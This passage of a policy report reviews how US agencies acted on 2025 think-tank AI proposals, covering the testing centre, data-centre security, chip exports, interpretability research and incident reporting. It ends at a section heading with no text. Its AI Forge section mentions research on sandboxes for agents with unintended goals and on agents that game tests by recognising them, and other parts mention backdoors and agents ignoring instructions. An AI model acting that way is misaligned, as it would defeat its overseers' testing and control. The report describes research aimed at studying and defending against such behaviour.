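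No direct evidence, such as a citation, copied text or an official's own account, has come to light that officials used a memo for any of these steps. Where the agencies explain the origins of their work, they name other sources. NIST says that the AI Action Plan prompted its report on the workshop, and NIST, NSA and CISA build their incident practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity guides. Hassett attributed the planned executive order to Mythos. Officials could also find a precedent for early testing in Biden's order, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results. Goldman observed that the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had come into office opposing.

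The accord's provision for outside auditors has a more immediate explanation than an old memo, because two of the companies had already promised something similar before they signed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. A few days earlier California, the home state of both companies, had passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

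The evidence that the think tanks were right is stronger for the institute itself. Because it survived 2025, the administration had a team experienced in testing frontier models when Mythos appeared. If Commerce had closed it, officials would have had to recruit scarce specialists during a crisis, the problem IFP described. IFP and FAS may not have been the reason it survived, since dozens of companies, non-profits and universities had asked Congress to make it permanent, and Anthropic had asked the White House for government testing in the same consultation.

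### Who the centre should answer to

By autumn 2026 the centre was moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

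The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost his job as CAISI director within days of starting, after administration officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

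Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's judgements, or alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Moving the centre's leaders under White House officials goes further than IFP appears to have recommended. Its submission asked for the institute to "report directly to key national security decision-makers", which could mean sending them findings or having them as bosses. The three tasks IFP proposed are mostly about findings. It wanted the institute to stay in NIST, where companies trusted it, and to supply analysis to people who could act on it. Because the move was informal, there is also no written record of who can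 change a report. IFP's submission contains no protection against political pressure on the results, and IFP wanted the White House to set the institute's priorities.

The objection is serious because the White House has a stake in the test results. OSTP coordinated a plan for American dominance in AI, and Trump promised in September that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. That promise gives him a reason to prefer reassuring results. But a warning about a model is of little use if it reaches the White House after the model's release, and the confusion over Burns's appointment shows that Commerce and the White House were not keeping each other informed. NIST could meet both concerns by sending its findings straight to security officials while keeping the final say over their content and publishing whatever is safe to publish.

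Publication, however, has faltered. ABC News says that the centre has stopped making its research public, and that Congress began asking why in August. That can't be entirely right, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, as well as the October advice on incidents. On 24 November the centre also issued a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what a person can do, with comments open until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). But a guide to testing doesn't show the public how any particular model performed, and it is the kind of work that IFP had expected from an institute without a clear national security mission.

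## Proposals on data centres and chip exports

Testing a model does little for national security if a foreign government can steal the model or buy the chips to train an equal one. In its March 2025 submission, the Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore also proposed faster access to permits and power for companies that build secure data centres, and looser export limits for companies that make their chips harder to smuggle.

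### Special Compute Zones

A Special Compute Zone is a region where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster in early 2025. Likely places include federal land, where local authorities have less control; old coal and nuclear sites, which already have heavy electrical equipment; and areas suited to geothermal power. Clusters for training models don't need to be near the models' users, so they can go wherever there is electricity.

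The trade depends on how much companies value speed. IFP put the cost of building a data centre at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, while electricity for the chip cost about $552 a year, or 5% as much. A company therefore loses far more when its chips stand idle for lack of power than when it pays a high price for power. But new transmission lines took ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. The government could offer companies something very valuable, at little cost to itself, by speeding up permits and equipment deliveries.

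IFP listed the legal powers that officials could use:

| Obstacle | Legal power | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits for turbines and transformers | Defense Production Act, Title I | Make suppliers fill designated orders before all others |
| Investors' reluctance to fund new kinds of power plant | Defense Production Act, Title III | Let the government lend money or promise to buy, with security conditions attached |
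| Slow environmental reviews | Emergency provision of the National Environmental Policy Act | Replace the usual review with a quicker one agreed with a White House council |
| Reviews of low-impact work, such as design or buying materials | Categorical exclusions under the same act | Let an agency skip the detailed study, and borrow exclusions from other agencies |
| Protected species on the site | National security exemption in the Endangered Species Act | Let the project proceed if the defence secretary finds it necessary |

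The borrowed exclusions are the safest of these, since Congress explicitly allowed them in 2023. The emergency provision is riskier. IFP's precedent was the 1990 Gulf War, and a court might not accept that a building programme lasting years is an emergency. IFP also conceded that using the Defense Production Act to avoid environmental review would break with current practice. Priority orders would also mean a longer wait for a utility that needs the same transformer.

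In return, companies would have to meet existing federal security standards, including the strictest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors. IFP did not think these standards would stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wanted government specialists to test the data centres' defences, screen staff and track equipment shipments. Federal programmes already attached similar conditions. For example, companies that took subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act had to promise not to expand certain advanced chipmaking in countries such as China.

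### A pilot at Security Level 4

IFP wanted AI data centres to reach Security Level 4 (SL-4) on a scale for protecting model weights that the RAND Corporation published in 2024. A data centre at this level could withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. IFP said that no AI training data centre had reached SL-4, but that one probably could within a few years if someone invested in it.

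IFP asked the Defense Department to build and run a pilot SL-4 cluster because the government's existing high-security data centres could not be copied as they were. Their designers prioritised secrecy and controlled access, whereas an AI cluster has to move huge amounts of data between thousands of chips at full speed. Staff would use the pilot to try out access controls, simulated attacks and monitoring, and to develop AI for national security. Private builders could then copy what worked. IFP gave neither a size nor a cost for the pilot, so officials would have had to work these out before budgeting for it.

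### How the security half of the bargain disappeared

President Biden had already put a version of this trade into a binding order. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which he signed six days before leaving office, told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The departments had to include several duties in the leases, as far as the law allowed:

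- **Security:** companies would follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights.
- **Testing:** they would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating the models they developed or ran at the site.
- **Ownership:** they would report who had invested in the project.
- **Power:** they would obtain enough new clean electricity to match the data centre's use hour by hour.

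The testing duty went beyond the proposal from IFP, which had asked companies only for better security. But IFP thought the order's security terms were too weak. It also objected that the order relied entirely on clean energy, when gas turbines would have to supply much of the power at first, and lacked a full plan for permits or equipment shortages. It asked Trump for a new order to fix these problems.

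Trump left Biden's order in force for six months. On 3 April 2025, the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) announced the first list of candidate sites. The department's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) set a goal of starting construction by the end of 2025 and having the data centres running by the end of 2027, practically the same dates as in Biden's order.

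On 23 July, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which revoked Biden's order. The new order covers any AI data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of IFP's minimum, as well as projects with at least $500 million in committed investment. Agencies had ten days to list the environmental exclusions that other agencies could borrow, as IFP had suggested. The Commerce Department was to arrange financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, officials are to presume that the money alone does not trigger an environmental review.

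The order speeds up permits for factories that make turbines and transformers, but it does not use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority. More importantly, it places no security duties on the companies it helps. It mentions security only in general terms. For example, leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations".

The plan has the same gap. In AGORA's copy, the heading on permits refers to speeding them up "while Guaranteeing Security". The security measure under it is a ban on foreign adversaries' equipment, which guards against sabotage through hardware but does much less to stop a hacker or a dishonest employee from copying a model.

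Neither order led the government to give companies faster permits in return for better security. Biden's came closest, but it attached the security requirements to leases on federal land, and Trump revoked the order before the Energy Department had invited companies to bid.

### What the sites and standards have produced

The Department of Energy chose four of the 16 sites for the first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In September 2025, it asked for proposals at all of these except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

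Savannah River shows how slowly even a favoured project can move. On 20 July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there for a one-gigawatt data centre. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* reports that the project would include two gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving later to nuclear power. The selection came almost seven months after the government's date for starting construction, and the data centre would be a fifth of the minimum size IFP had set.

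The Wilson Center found no completed data centres attributable to the plan by late August 2026. An expansion of a data centre in Richmond was the first to enter FAST-41, a federal scheme for coordinating permits, and a site in Ohio followed. There was no evidence yet that permits were arriving sooner. Amentum still faced negotiations, permits, and safety and security reviews. Since the government owns the land, it could still use the lease to demand strong protection for AI models, but Trump's order does not require it to.

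Work on a security standard started later and has made less progress. The AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, meant mainly for military and intelligence use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026), a first draft of NIST SP 800-239, came out in July 2026. It divides a data centre's computers into four zones, for outside access, management, computing and storage, and describes how an attacker could get into each. Attackers could tamper with firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, and the damage can survive a complete reinstallation. They could also use distillation, which means sending a model vast numbers of questions and training a cheaper copy on the answers. The draft recommends measures such as logging users' queries and watching closely for data leaving the site.

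Private companies do not have to follow the draft. It also covers only the computing environment and leaves protection of the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to other guidance. IFP had wanted binding requirements on suppliers and staff. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that the draft "implements" the plan's call for standards. This is an overstatement, because Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis as groundwork for guidelines that NIST has yet to write. The comment period closed on 25 September.

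Even a finished standard would need an agency to promote or enforce it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centres are not on the government's list of critical infrastructure, so no federal agency leads on their security. In March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked the White House to designate them as critical infrastructure.

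The SL-4 pilot has made the least progress. According to the Wilson Center, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing. The NNSA also opened its first agency-wide cloud for secret nuclear data. Neither is a cluster where engineers could learn to protect frontier model training from a foreign state.

### Looser limits for chips that can prove where they are

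IFP's main export proposal started from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, with an exception for small buyers. Each company could have received up to 1,700 chips as powerful as the H100 a year without a licence, and the rule set no limit on the number of such companies in a country.

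IFP showed how smugglers could exploit the licence exemption for small orders. Someone in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore sets up 60 shell companies online, and each orders 1,700 chips. Together they receive 102,000 chips, enough for one of the largest data centres then under construction. The smuggler then sends the chips on to China.

IFP proposed responding to smuggling by tightening limits only on chips that are easy to smuggle, instead of the usual approach of tightening them for everyone. It called this a conditional export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, would name the countries where it suspected large-scale smuggling and sharply cut the number of chips that a company there could import unconditionally. The company could still import its full limit of 1,700 chips if the additional ones had a feature such as location verification.

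One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message that only that chip can answer, using a secret key built into it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. With servers in several places, an exporter could often confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in northern China. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device, so IFP also wanted research into tamper-resistant chips.

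Chip companies would benefit because they could keep selling in countries that might otherwise face a blanket limit. The bureau could detect missing chips without sending inspectors to every warehouse. The idea also appears in a chapter by Tao Burga in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), which IFP published with three other groups, including the conservative American Compass.

The main objection is that customers may not trust a chip that reports to a foreign government. IFP said the features must protect privacy and contain no "back doors" or "kill switches". But it also suggested that later chips might use offline licensing to enforce limits on where they run and who uses them. If a chip needs a valid licence to work, the issuer can disable it by refusing to renew the licence, which is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. Location checks alone avoid this problem because they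 report where a chip is without controlling what it does.

In May 2025, days before most of the diffusion rule's limits were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, including the exception that IFP wanted to amend. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration said it would replace the rule with a less burdensome, more targeted one. Without the limits, smuggling became easier. A single front company in Malaysia or Singapore could order as many chips as it liked without a licence, so a smuggler no longer needed 60 front companies, although sending the chips on to China was still illegal.

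The AI Action Plan included location verification. It directed the Commerce Department and White House offices to "explore" using it to check that chips were not in countries of concern. The plan left out the reward of looser limits, which was IFP's reason for expecting companies to cooperate. Senator Tom Cotton had already proposed a mandate instead. His Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that could show customers where their chips were, so part of the technology was available without a mandate. The Wilson Center's August 2026 review does not list a location requirement among the administration's results.

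### The H20 and the limit on memory speed

Before 2025, US export controls mainly limited how fast a chip could calculate. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below that limit but gave it very fast memory. IFP wanted the US to control the H20 in the same category as the H100.

Memory speed matters because a chip running a language model must read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a word or part of a word. Suppose the weights take up 40 gigabytes. A chip that reads four terabytes a second can read them at most 100 times a second, while one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can read them at most 40 times. This is a simplification, since one reading can serve several users at once, but it explains why a chip with modest computing power can still be excellent at running a trained model.

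IFP proposed controlling any data-centre AI chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that reads more than two terabytes a second in total.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Over the proposed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese AI chip in March 2025 | 1.6 | No |
| Nvidia H100, already controlled | 3.35 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.0 | Yes, at twice the limit |

By these figures, the H20 reads its memory about 20% faster than the H100, and IFP estimates that it also runs models about 20% faster. The limit was just above what Chinese companies could make themselves, so American firms could still have sold chips as good as the Chinese ones.

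IFP argued that running models had become a security issue for two reasons. New reasoning models improve their answers by doing far more computation after the user asks a question, and developers use existing models to generate training data for the next ones. A country with plenty of H20s could therefore use them to build better models as well as to serve customers.

US policy at first came close to IFP's proposal. In April 2025, less than a month after the submissions closed, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or networking speed. The limit was about twice as high as the one IFP had proposed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had also wanted controls on more types of chip, and members of Congress had pressed for action on the H20 in particular.

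The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Steptoe suggested that Trump may have reversed course to keep the world's AI systems running on American chips, and noted that Congress was scrutinising the decision.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which officials would consider each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default. The rule applied to chips with less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than three times IFP's limit. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States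 and show that American buyers would still have enough supply. IFP had wanted conditions on exports, but these apply to the sale, and none requires a security feature in the chip.

The Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the administration had "yet to make major revisions" to Biden-era controls on advanced chips. That is fair if it refers to which chips need a licence, but the government's willingness to grant licences for China had changed considerably, and this matters at least as much to Nvidia and its customers.

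### Should American companies sell these chips to China?

The best argument for selling is that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Chinese AI developers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from domestic suppliers, who then have the money and experience to improve. Developers who write software for those chips may never switch back to American ones. If Chinese chips become good enough to export, the United States could lose foreign customers and know less about what China is building. IFP itself accepted part of this argument, warning that broad bans encourage foreign manufacturers to redesign their products without American components. Sales also bring in revenue that American companies can spend on developing better chips.

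The case against selling starts from the view that a shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". On IFP's figures, the H20 read its memory two and a half times as fast as the best Chinese alternative. Selling it gave Chinese developers a faster chip than they could buy at home, and nobody can recall the chips if relations worsen. It is also doubtful that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, because the Chinese government has reasons to support domestic chipmakers whether or not Nvidia may sell there. In August 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

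The case for restricting a chip depends on how far it outperforms its Chinese rival. When the two are about equal, a ban costs American firms revenue and barely slows Chinese developers. When the American chip is far ahead, each sale immediately closes part of the gap for the buyer, while the benefit of keeping customers loyal is distant and uncertain. In early 2025 the H20 was well ahead at running models, so the case for restricting it was strong, and the case for restricting the H200 was even stronger. But a fixed limit becomes outdated as Chinese chips improve, and IFP did not say how often the bureau should revise the two-terabyte figure.

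### Money to enforce the rules

Any of these controls would depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security, which IFP described as underfunded, understaffed and reliant on outdated technology. One shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost twice the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. IFP asked Congress to grant the extra $32 million that the bureau had requested for 2025.

It also suggested ways to pay for enforcement without relying entirely on the annual budget. The bureau could charge for some licence applications. It could use part of the fines it collects to reward whistleblowers, as the financial markets regulator does. A law like the one that covers fraud against the government could also let private individuals sue companies that break export rules and keep a share of the penalty. All three would need Congress to act.

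The AI Action Plan gave the bureau more work but did not propose more money. It called for closer work with intelligence agencies and more checks on exported chips, especially in countries where the bureau has no officer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models. Congress had increased the bureau's annual budget in January 2026 from $191 million to about $235 million, a larger increase than IFP had sought a year earlier. Because the money came through the ordinary budget process, comparing IFP's submission with the plan alone would miss it.

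### Which proposals companies wanted

The parts of IFP's programme that companies liked moved fastest. Faster permits and access to federal land cost them nothing, and many had asked for both. Two days before the plan came out, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and urged the government to address regulatory obstacles to building. Trump put the permitting and land half of the bargain into a binding order. A year later, the security half, which would have cost builders money and perhaps delayed them, had produced only a voluntary draft.

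Export limits directly reduce companies' sales. Nvidia recorded a charge of about $4.5 billion after the government restricted exports of its H20 chip, so it had a strong financial reason to oppose the decision. Location verification was cheaper for chipmakers but could still deter foreign customers. The plan called only for exploring it.

Industry was divided, however. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, had asked for tighter chip controls. The government was also willing to impose a large loss on Nvidia, though only for three months. Companies' interests therefore explain much about which proposals advanced, but officials' own views on China and trade also mattered.

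IFP had designed its bargain to overcome this problem. Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress said in a talk that the government would speed up energy permits for companies that met AI security standards. Companies would meet the standards to get the permits. But permits and security standards come from different offices under different laws, so officials could easily adopt one without the other. A lease is harder to split because a company cannot use the land without accepting the terms. If the government still wants this bargain, the negotiations at Savannah River are one of its few chances to make it.

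## Proposals on research, biological threats, purchasing and visas

Interpretability research had fewer opponents than most of what the think tanks proposed, because no company loses money when the government pays universities to study how AI models work. Chip controls, by contrast, reduce Nvidia's sales.

### Interpretability and the DARPA programme

Engineers can inspect every number in an AI model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. FAS and IFP both proposed a research effort to solve this problem, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, but they wanted to organise it differently.

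The Federation of American Scientists wanted the president to set up a "Public-Private National Initiative for AI Explainability" by executive order. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead the research because it had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. NIST would write benchmarks, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund universities, and the Energy Department would supply computing power. AI companies would share costs and give researchers access to advanced models. The initiative would also define "common tasks", standard problems with shared scoring, so that researchers could compare methods of explaining models. The White House would ask Congress for several years of funding.

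The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that defence and intelligence agencies describe what they need to know about a model, then offer prizes and promise in advance to buy tools that meet their criteria. An agency could, for example, commit to buying the first tool that reliably finds hidden backdoors. Taxpayers would pay only for success, but a university team needs money for salaries long before it has a result. IFP's idea of separate prizes for different parts of the problem would only partly solve this.

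The White House conceded in its AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood". It also widened the DARPA programme to include AI control (keeping a system within its operator's intentions) and adversarial robustness (making a system hard to trick or sabotage).

DARPA and NSF launched the programme as AI Forge on 1 June 2026. In January, DARPA had held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on the problems to work on. DARPA and NSF's guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), quotes the plan's recommendation in full and mentions conversations with the people who wrote the plan. Few of the plan's recommendations have such clear documentation linking them to an agency's action.

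The guide sets out 15 research challenges. One is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision, because many current methods show only that some feature was correlated with it. Another is to trace an AI agent's failure after a long series of steps back to its origin, without looking inside the model. Under AI control, DARPA wants "sandboxes", or closed environments, whose designers assume that the agent inside may have goals its operator did not intend. It also wants tests that a capable agent cannot game by recognising that it is being tested.

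These are close to the fears about losing control of AI that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had described to the White House in technical language. CAISI's published reports on Chinese models barely discuss them. AI Forge is therefore the best evidence that the safety-minded groups' less familiar concerns reached a working federal programme, regardless of who brought them there.

The programme is far smaller than the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion. DARPA expected to make several awards in each round, mostly between $750,000 and $3 million, for projects lasting up to a year. In the first round it capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, excluding computing power, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. Twenty projects at that cap would cost $30 million. DARPA used ordinary research awards rather than the prizes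 and purchase commitments IFP proposed. But it did ask teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which fits FAS's wish for tools that anyone could use.

Universities were keen to take part. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first call for interest, and by 26 August the programme's forum had 129 member institutions. The first round of applications had closed by then, but GovSignals listed no active projects or published results. In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed new challenges, including how to control AI systems that carry out research on their own, but named no winners from the first round. The government has started the programme, but there is no public sign yet that any laboratory has received money.

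Meanwhile, researchers at leading companies have moved away from the kind of project FAS and IFP had in mind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Smith and colleagues.

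This could mean that mapping a model completely was always too ambitious, and that IFP was too hopeful in 2025 when it suggested that theoretical breakthroughs might be near. But it also strengthens IFP's case for public money, which was that companies neglect research that has no early commercial use. If companies now leave the long-term mapping to others, someone else has to pay for it, and one-year projects are a poor way to fund long-term work.

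### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a non-profit that hires a full-time team of scientists and engineers to build a research tool, then gives it to everyone else. For example, it could develop a much cheaper way for neuroscientists to trace the connections between brain cells. This work may not suit a university laboratory, which relies on students who each need papers of their own, or a company, which needs something to sell.

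According to MIT, Rodriques first described the model in the last chapter of his 2019 PhD thesis. The next year his co-author Marblestone, then a fellow at FAS, interviewed scientists in dozens of fields and found the same gap in many of them. Their Day One memo came out in September 2020.

Donors acted on the proposal years before the government did. By July 2025, Stephenson and colleagues wrote, focused research organisations had raised more than $100 million from philanthropy. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the founders of one group that sets up these organisations counted almost a dozen launches in four years. When the White House recommended "long-term agreements" to support focused research organisations "or other similar entities", it was endorsing a model that donors had already funded.

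NSF followed up in December 2025 by asking for advice on a programme called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* links to an interview with Rodriques and Marblestone whose title calls these labs "FRO-style". By May 2026 NSF had renamed the programme X-Labs and raised the sum to $1.5 billion over ten years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NSF Announces $1.5 Billion X-Labs Initiative to Pursue Generational Breakthrough Science Efforts* (2026). In its original announcement, NSF promised the teams operational independence and payment tied to milestones.

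IFP also contributed to this idea. *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, which it published in January 2022 through a joint scheme with the Day One Project, argued that the government should support independent research organisations as a group. In August 2025, IFP co-founder Caleb Watney proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs", each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. NSF's budget for such labs averages $150 million a year, enough for 3 to 15 labs of that size.

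In 2020, Rodriques and Marblestone proposed funding work that neither universities nor companies had reason to do, whereas NSF wants its X-Labs to develop technology that private investors will eventually take over. The first two X-Labs competitions cover scientific instruments and the connections needed for quantum computers. Both are reasonable subjects for such a lab, but neither has much to do with the safety of advanced AI.

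### Laboratories, datasets and shared computing

FAS had asked the Energy Department to combine AI models of physics and chemistry with "self-driving labs", in which robots make and test new materials around the clock. Each result would improve the model, which would then suggest a better experiment. The plan called for automated laboratories in several sciences, with NSF, the Energy Department and others paying for them.

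NSF has gone furthest. The Wilson Center reports that it announced a $400 million network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely, with $380 million from NSF and the rest from philanthropy. The Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, the Genesis Mission, began in November 2025, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*. By July 2026 the department had chosen projects to fund, including six involving researchers at the University of Southern California (Brooks 2026, *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards*).

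FAS wanted the government to pay for collecting new scientific data. Officials would identify which datasets biologists lacked, certify automated ways of gathering them and host the results for anyone to use. The White House mostly chose cheaper measures. Its plan would reward grant applicants who had released good datasets and require federally funded researchers to disclose certain data that their AI models use. These rules should make more existing data public, but they do little to produce data that laboratories have not yet had a reason to collect.

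The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lends researchers computing power, data and models, began as an NSF pilot in 2024, according to a House Science Committee briefing (2026). FAS asked the White House to make it permanent by backing a bill and including NAIRR in the president's budget request. The plan proposed "a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" but did not mention a bill or a budget.

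By August 2026 NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in every state, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF figures cited by the Wilson Center. The figures don't measure how much computing power a typical team receives or what it achieves with it. NAIRR depends heavily on contributors who could stop giving, and FAS wanted a law and a regular budget to reduce that risk.

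IFP's two other research proposals had less success. It wanted agencies to offer prizes for American open-source models, under a 2010 law that allows such competitions. Some prizes would go to models for scientific work, such as drug discovery. Others would go to general models, if their makers could prove that the models contained no backdoors and would be of little use for harm even after release. The White House also wanted to encourage open models, but its plan contains no prizes and relies instead on cheaper access to computing and meetings with small businesses.

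IFP also proposed using AI to write mathematical proofs that software has no bugs. Experts can already write such proofs, but they needed five years to verify one small operating system core, seL4. IFP wanted the Defense Department, DARPA and NSF to fund training data, methods for old software that is too expensive to rewrite, and trials on critical infrastructure. The plan left this proposal out. DARPA's related CLARA programme, described in Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, aims to make AI systems more dependable by combining them with rule-based reasoning, and would not protect ordinary software such as the kind that runs a water plant.

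### A toolbox for buying AI

In its March 2025 submission, FAS condensed Clara Langevin's memo into a request that the General Services Administration (GSA) build the guidance website she proposed. The White House also assigned its "toolbox" to GSA, but mainly for choosing among AI models. The toolbox would also let officials see how other agencies use AI.

GSA built something close to the White House's version. In August 2025 it opened USAi, a secure site where agencies can try chatbots, coding tools and document summaries and compare their performance. GovCIO reports that agencies can use it for free. GSA also offers purchasing help through Buy AI and has agreements with commercial AI suppliers under OneGov. USAi opened within weeks of the plan's release, so GSA had almost certainly begun work on it before then.

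Easier access to models solves only part of the problem that Langevin described. The typical official in her account had no trouble finding a vendor but did not know at which stage to assess a system's risks. A good guide for that official also depends on what earlier buyers learned, and the Government Accountability Office had found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting such lessons. If one agency discovers too late that its contract lets the vendor train models on government data, and nobody records the mistake, the next agency may sign the same terms.

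The Wilson Center notes that a start-up may have to raise money twice in the time a new supplier needs to get through one government contracting cycle. A catalogue of approved models does not help a start-up that runs out of money before it is listed.

### Synthetic DNA and biological tests

Biologists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which mails them the molecule. Careful companies compare every order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks matter more if AI helps people design pathogens, because they still have to obtain the DNA.

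A 2024 framework already requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. In the plan, the White House called for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and extending it to every institution with federal research money. It also told OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. Without such sharing, a customer turned away by one company can try another, or split an order among several so that none sees the whole sequence.

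Neither of the two main submissions, from FAS and IFP in March 2025, had asked for this, so the White House went further than both on DNA screening. But by late August 2026 the Wilson Center had found no new government-wide rule backed by enforcement, and no system for sharing information about customers. It said some of the work may be secret. Secrecy is more plausible for intelligence on suspicious buyers than for a funding rule, because laboratories have to know about a rule to follow it. Even an enforced funding rule would not cover private buyers who take no federal money.

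FAS mainly wanted the government to test AI tools used in biological research, such as those that could identify mutations that help a virus evade a vaccine. It proposed that the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security run a "Bio Capability Evaluations" programme. The Energy Department would provide a protected environment for continuous tests, and the results would feed into intelligence assessments. The White House gave most biological testing to CAISI instead. CAISI has since published work on general-purpose models, but much less on the specialised tools that worried FAS.

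### Reporting incidents and sharing threats

FAS's incident hub and the plan's AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would both collect reports of problems with AI, but they would serve different people.

| | FAS's incident hub | The plan's AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | An agency such as NIST | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director |
| What people would report | Failures and misuse of AI systems in use, as well as security incidents | Threats to the security of AI systems |
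| Who would learn from it | The government and others exposed to the same risk | Operators of critical infrastructure |
| What FAS or the plan built on | Incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity | Existing ways of sharing information about cyber threats |

The AI-ISAC would be a poor substitute for FAS's hub because many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers, such as an agent ignoring its instructions, involve no outside attacker. The AI-ISAC could warn other power companies if attackers corrupted one company's AI training data. But if a hospital's AI system kept sending seriously ill patients home with no attacker involved, the report would belong in the hub.

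The hub's weakness is that a company could choose not to report an embarrassing failure. FAS proposed offering confidentiality in return for reports, and hoped that companies would find the shared information useful. An agency could have set up a small version without a new law. NIST has begun work on AI incidents but has not yet built a way to share incident reports. The Wilson Center's review does not mention the AI-ISAC among the administration's results.

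### Visas for AI researchers and founders

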